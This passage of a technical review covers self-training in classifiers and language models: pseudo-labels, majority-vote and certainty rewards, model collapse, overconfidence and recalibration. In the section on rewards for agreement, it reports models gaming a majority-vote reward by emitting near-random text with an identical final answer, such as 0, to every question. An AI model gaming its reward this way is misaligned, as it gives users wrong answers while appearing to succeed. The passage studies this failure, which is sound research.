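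Lee's results on handwritten digits fit that account. With 600 labelled images and 60,000 unlabelled ones, pseudo-labels reduced the error rate on test images from 8.6% to 5.0%. The average entropy of predictions on unlabelled images fell from 0.035 to 0.007. Lee did not measure calibration, so it is unclear whether confidence rose more than accuracy.

### Confirmation bias

If a pseudo-label is wrong, the network learns the error, becomes more confident in it and produces the same label again. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues measured it on the CIFAR-10 photographs in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019). They used the network's full probabilities as labels, which had worked better than a single class, but also added an entropy penalty that pushed each label towards one class. During training, the network became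 much more certain about the images it got wrong.

They tried two remedies. One is mixup, which trains the network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportions. A blend of 60% cat and 40% dog is labelled 60% "cat" and 40% "dog", so complete certainty is no longer the best answer. The other guarantees that at least 16 images in every batch of 100 have true labels. An ordinary batch contains about one, because only 500 images in the dataset are labelled. The table gives the error rates.

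| | 500 labelled images | 4,000 labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-labels alone | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| With 16 true labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| With mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| With both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Networks trained only on the labelled images, with slightly better image augmentation, had error rates of about 44% with 500 labels and 19% with 4,000. Pseudo-labels alone therefore helped a network that started with 4,000 true labels and probably harmed one that started with 500. The remedies also reduced the certainty of wrong predictions, but they did not work equally well on every network. With 500 labels and both remedies, a different network still had an error rate of 29.5%, which fell when Arazo and colleagues added dropout and more augmentation.

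### A vote among a language model's own answers

In language models, the usual counterpart of a pseudo-label is an answer chosen by vote. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had a model answer each question many times, reasoning step by step, and took the most common answer. They then fine-tuned the model on every line of reasoning that led to that answer.

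Training on the majority answer can raise a test score without adding any knowledge. In the earlier calculation about rewards for right answers, a calibrated model gave one answer 60% of the time and another 40%. Always giving the likelier answer raised its accuracy from 52% to 60% but left it overconfident by 40 points. Training on the majority answer can have the same effect without an answer key.

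In *Beyond Accuracy: The Role of Calibration in Self-Improving Large Language Models*, Liangjie Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models become more overconfident over several rounds of self-improvement. They had Llama 2 7B and a reasoning model of similar size answer multiple-choice questions, then criticise and revise their own answers. For both models, high-confidence answers were less accurate by the fifth round. Expected calibration error (ECE) generally rose.

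This is only indirect evidence about self-training, because most of these loops changed the prompt, not the model's weights. When the researchers did fine-tune the models, on an existing dataset of self-corrections, calibration improved for Llama 2 and worsened for the reasoning model. In the abstract they recommend recalibrating after every round, but in the results section they report the lowest ECE from recalibrating once at the end.

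### Rewards for agreement and certainty

Starting in 2025, researchers used majority voting to set rewards in reinforcement learning, which let them train without an answer key. The model answers a question many times, and each answer earns 1 point if it matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. The model then updates, and the process repeats with new questions.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 32 answers per question. Accuracy on unseen mathematics problems at first rose as fast as it did when the reward was based on correct answers, and it peaked at about twice the starting model's accuracy. On the hardest of three training sets, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while training on correct answers kept improving the model.

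The collapse coincided with a sudden jump in the reward, because the model had found an easier way to make its answers agree. It wrote nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives a milder example from a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science questions. In one problem, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so every attempt earned full marks.

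Other methods reward the model's certainty directly. Self-certainty, for example, measures how far the next-token probabilities are from an even split, averaged over the answer. This turns Grandvalet and Bengio's penalty into a reward, but without the true labels their method also used. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several base models with such rewards. Accuracy usually rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below its starting level, although a model specialised in mathematics kept improving.

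Most of the early gain came from following instructions better, and only a little from better reasoning. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of direction in the reasoning, became rarer as training went on. Assistants that had already been post-trained improved little or got worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the assistants' low initial entropy, which leaves little uncertainty to remove.

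Steps are hard to compare between studies because they cover different numbers of questions. The table converts them approximately.

| Reward | Turning point | Questions seen by then |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy peaks at about 20 steps | 2,600 |
| Majority vote (Shafayat and colleagues) | Accuracy peaks at 400 to 600 steps | 6,400 to 9,600 |
| Majority vote, most stable settings (He and colleagues) | Collapse at about 1,000 steps | 70,000 |

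The last row comes from *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which compared five such rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Careful tuning delayed the decline but never prevented it. The model declined in different ways depending on the reward. A reward for the probability of the whole answer favoured very short answers, because each extra token lowers the product. Rewards for low average entropy led to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly.

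He and colleagues also trained the model on each of 25 problems separately, using a certainty reward. For 22 of the problems, training did not change whether the model's preferred answer was correct, but the model became more confident in its answer. For two, the model went from a wrong answer to a right one, and for one it went from right to wrong.

Their theory explains why. If the most common answer never changes, every update raises its probability until the model gives it every time. This is an improvement only if the answer was right to begin with.

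Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training early, using a small labelled set to detect when accuracy peaks. This avoids the worst outcomes, but the calculation above suggests that a model can be overconfident well before its accuracy starts to fall. None of these experiments measured calibration while accuracy was still rising.

### How early the wrong answer wins

When two answers have similar probabilities, the most common one can change from one set of samples to another. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, the less likely answer wins the vote 38% of the time with nine samples and about 16% of the time with 99. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from cases in which the model's most likely answer is wrong. Taking more samples reduces only the sampling error.

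In test-time reinforcement learning, a model trains on the same unlabelled questions it has to answer. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how chance can affect which answer the model learns. If an answer wins a vote by luck, the update makes that answer more likely, which raises its chance of winning the next vote. The lead soon becomes too large for later votes to reverse. In one simulated question with two close leaders and eight samples per vote, the answer that started in second place won 30% of the time.

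They then trained three language models on multiple-choice questions, counting a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They kept training on 1,792 decided questions, and the leading answer never changed in any of them. On hard questions that answer was often wrong, which left the model at least 95% confident in a wrong answer that further voting could not correct.

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. It proposes giving more weight to answers that an outside tool has checked, which adds information that the vote lacks.

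### Why wrong votes can still improve a model

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) found that many wrong majority answers become right when a model trains on its own votes. On unseen problems, this happened about three times as often as chance variation would explain, which would not be expected if voting only reinforced what the model already prefers.

They attribute this to the model learning from many questions at once. In their measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, and the rest came from the other questions in the batch. Wrong labels therefore matter mainly if they all push the model in the same direction. A hundred errors of size 1 add up to about 10 if their directions are unrelated, but to 100 if they all point the same way.

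In five models, the errors from majority votes were almost unrelated to one another, and the average update pointed in the same direction as one based on correct answers. In one batch, the majority was wrong on 76 questions, but the update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. Randomly reversing up to 30% of correct rewards did not change the update's direction. The direction did change when the same share was reversed by a single rule that penalised the longest correct responses and rewarded the shortest wrong ones.

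This seems to conflict with the finding that models lock into wrong answers on some questions, but the experiments differ in how often a model sees each question. Hwang and colleagues trained on the same few questions for hundreds of steps. Wilson and colleagues expect errors to build up when a model revisits the same questions. They also expect the method to fail on widespread misconceptions, because those produce errors in the same direction.

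Their result concerns accuracy and does not rule out overconfidence. Training on correct answers still made the majority answer more accurate than training on votes did, and training on votes mainly made single answers agree with the majority, as in the calculation above. Even rewards based on an answer key inflate confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that the best strategy under such rewards can put all the probability on a single response unless something in the training preserves entropy.

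### Why self-training need not raise confidence

A pseudo-label is always the model's most likely answer, and the result of a vote usually is. If a model instead trains on answers sampled at random from its own probabilities, nothing pushes its confidence up on average. Take the classifier that gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 30%. If it draws its label at random, "cat" comes up 70% of the time and widens the gap between the scores by 0.3. "Dog" comes up 30% of the time and narrows it by 0.7. The average change is

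0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0

The same holds for any model that trains with cross-entropy on exact samples from its own distribution p. If ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, the expected gradient is

Σ p(y) · ∇ln p(y) = Σ ∇p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = ∇1 = 0

The sum runs over all possible outputs y. The last step holds because probabilities always add up to 1, whatever the parameters.

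The argument covers only the average update. The counting model in the early collapse experiments also kept each word's expected frequency constant, but random errors eventually left it with a single word. This process is slow when there are many samples. If a model becomes much more confident within a few rounds, the cause is probably some departure from exact sampling.

### Five rounds of self-training

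Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, used this argument to find out where the extra confidence comes from. They ran the following loop on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, with its reasoning mode switched off:

1. The model answers 3,000 trivia and search-engine questions, once each, at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95.
2. It trains on its own 3,000 answers for two passes, with no check on whether they are right.
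3. The updated model answers the same questions again, for five rounds in total.

After each round, they tested the model on 600 multiple-choice questions that were not part of the loop. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it gave to the option letters, after correcting for its general preference for some letters.

The original model was already overconfident, with a mean confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 57.3%. Its confidence had little room to rise, and anything that lowered it would have looked like an improvement. The researchers therefore calibrated the original model first, using half of the test questions to choose a temperature. They applied the same temperature to the later models and measured overconfidence on the other half. The temperature was about 10.5, where 1 means no correction. The table gives averages over three runs.

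| | Original model | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| AUROC | 0.711 | 0.704 |
| Change in overconfidence from a calibrated start | – | +4.9 points |
| Accuracy on the most confident fifth | 86.7% | 80.0% |

Accuracy and overall discrimination hardly changed, but the model became more confident. A benchmark that measured only accuracy would not have shown a problem. Without the initial calibration, ECE rose by just 1.5 points, so it would have shown little either.

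The last row matters most to someone who checks only uncertain answers. Of the 120 questions in the most confident fifth, the original model got 16 wrong, and the later models got 24 wrong on average. A single temperature cannot fix this because it does not change which answers the model ranks highest. AUROC reflects little of the increase because it gives equal weight to comparisons across the whole range of confidence.

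### Repeated fitting and truncated sampling

The loop departs from exact sampling in two ways. The first is top-p sampling, which drops the least likely tokens. If the most likely token has a probability of 96%, exact sampling would choose a different token 4% of the time, but sampling with a top-p of 0.95 never does. Training on these samples pushes the 96% probability towards 100%. Top-p left only one possible choice for 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds, so truncation removes more variety as the model becomes more confident.

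The other departure is that the model trains on each answer twice. After the first pass, the answer is no longer a random sample from the model's distribution, because the model has already moved towards it. In the cat and dog example, one pass on a randomly drawn label lowers the average entropy of the prediction only slightly, from 0.88 bits to 0.86. A second pass on the same label lowers it to 0.80. The steps are much larger than in real training, but they show how repetition pushes the model further towards whichever answer it happened to draw.

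Sumit and colleagues removed each departure in turn and measured how much of the entropy of its answers the model kept per round.

| Training | Entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard loop | 79.5% |
| Exact sampling, two passes | 85.6% |
| Top-p sampling, two passes on half the answers | 88.1% |
| Top-p sampling, one pass | 94.4% |
| Exact sampling, one pass | 100.3% |

The model kept less entropy after two passes on half the answers than after one pass on all of them, even though both took the same number of training steps, so repetition does harm beyond the extra training it involves. When the researchers removed both departures, entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts, but they ran that version only once.

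Although entropy stayed flat in this run, the model's confidence on the multiple-choice questions ended 7.3 points too low. The zero-gradient argument applies to the answers the model trains on, so it does not guarantee anything about confidence on a different kind of question. Sumit and colleagues suggest that training on tokens the model already expects raises confidence, while shifting weight towards tokens it is unsure of lowers it.

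### Recalibration without labels

If self-training mainly changes how confident a model is overall, a new temperature after each round should correct most of the change. Choosing one normally requires labelled examples. Sumit and colleagues instead matched entropy on unlabelled test questions, using a simpler version of a method by Luo and colleagues. They adjusted the temperature until the average entropy of the model's predictions equalled that of the calibrated original model.

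For all but one of the training methods tested, the ECE with entropy matching was within 1 point of the ECE with a temperature chosen using labels. In the standard loop, the ECE was 9.0 points with or without entropy matching, because the model had not drifted far. Entropy matching helped much more when the drift was large. An 8-billion-parameter model trained only on correct reference answers had an ECE of 24.7 points with its original temperature, 5.7 with entropy matching and 5.9 with a temperature chosen using labels.

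Entropy matching works here because accuracy, and so the right level of confidence, hardly changed. If accuracy had fallen from 57% to 37%, matching the old entropy would have kept mean confidence near 57%, about 20 points too high. Entropy matching therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence when accuracy falls under distribution shift or collapses after long training on votes.

### What the remedies for collapse do to confidence

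Sumit and colleagues also tested several remedies in the same loop. Truncated cross-entropy ignores tokens that the model already predicts confidently. An entropy bonus rewards spread-out predictions. Focal loss gives each token less weight the more confidently the model predicts it. In one common version, a token with a probability of 50% gets a weight of 0.25, and one with a probability of 90% gets 0.01. They also tried training on two exact samples per question, and replacing half of the model's answers with correct reference answers.

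The table shows the results after five rounds. Negative figures in the first column mean that the model became underconfident.

| Training | Change in overconfidence, points | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | +4.9 | 0.704 | 80.0% |
| One pass | −1.7 | 0.727 | 84.4% |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −1.9 | 0.714 | 83.1% |
| Entropy bonus | 0.0 | 0.715 | 83.1% |
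| Two exact samples per question | −6.9 | 0.742 | 88.3% |
| Focal loss | −13.2 | 0.742 | 90.8% |
| Half reference answers | −19.0 | 0.720 | 88.1% |

None of the remedies noticeably reduced accuracy. Some kept the model close to calibrated but did not clearly improve its overall ranking of right answers above wrong ones. Focal loss and two samples per question improved the ranking but made the model underconfident.

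Adding real data is the best-supported defence against collapse, and it changed confidence more than any other remedy in the table. The figure of −19.0 depends on the temperature chosen at the start. Without temperature scaling, the same model still had an ECE of about 32 points, down from 39, so by that measure the reference answers only made an overconfident model less overconfident. But a developer who had calibrated the original model and kept the old temperature would now have a model that was far too cautious. Entropy matching reduced that model's ECE from 19.2 points to 7.4.

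Fu and colleagues had proved that filtering by confidence can prevent collapse, but a simple version tried by Sumit and colleagues made overconfidence worse. When they trained the model on the half of its answers that it was most confident about, overconfidence rose by 4.6 points, compared with a change of −0.3 when they trained it on a random half. One would expect a rise, because selecting confident answers gives the model its least varied output to learn from. The result comes from a single run with one selection rule, and in Fu and colleagues' method a fixed base model instead scores several candidates for each question.

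The comparison is small, covering one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one set of 600 questions, with three runs for each remedy in the table. The researchers repeated only the temperature experiments on the 8-billion-parameter model. Many of the differences in AUROC are between 0.02 and 0.04, and the significance tests were not adjusted for the number of comparisons. Confidence in option letters may also behave differently from confidence in free-form answers or confidence stated in words. The study set out to test whether calibration worsens before accuracy does, and only one of three runs supported that. The researchers drew the distinction between overall confidence and discrimination after seeing the data.

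The remedies can be combined with recalibration. After entropy matching, the model trained with focal loss had an AUROC of 0.750, compared with 0.699 for the standard loop, and its ECE fell from 14.7 points to 9.4. Entropy matching needed no labels in the later rounds, but calibrating the original model to set the target entropy still required 300 labelled questions.
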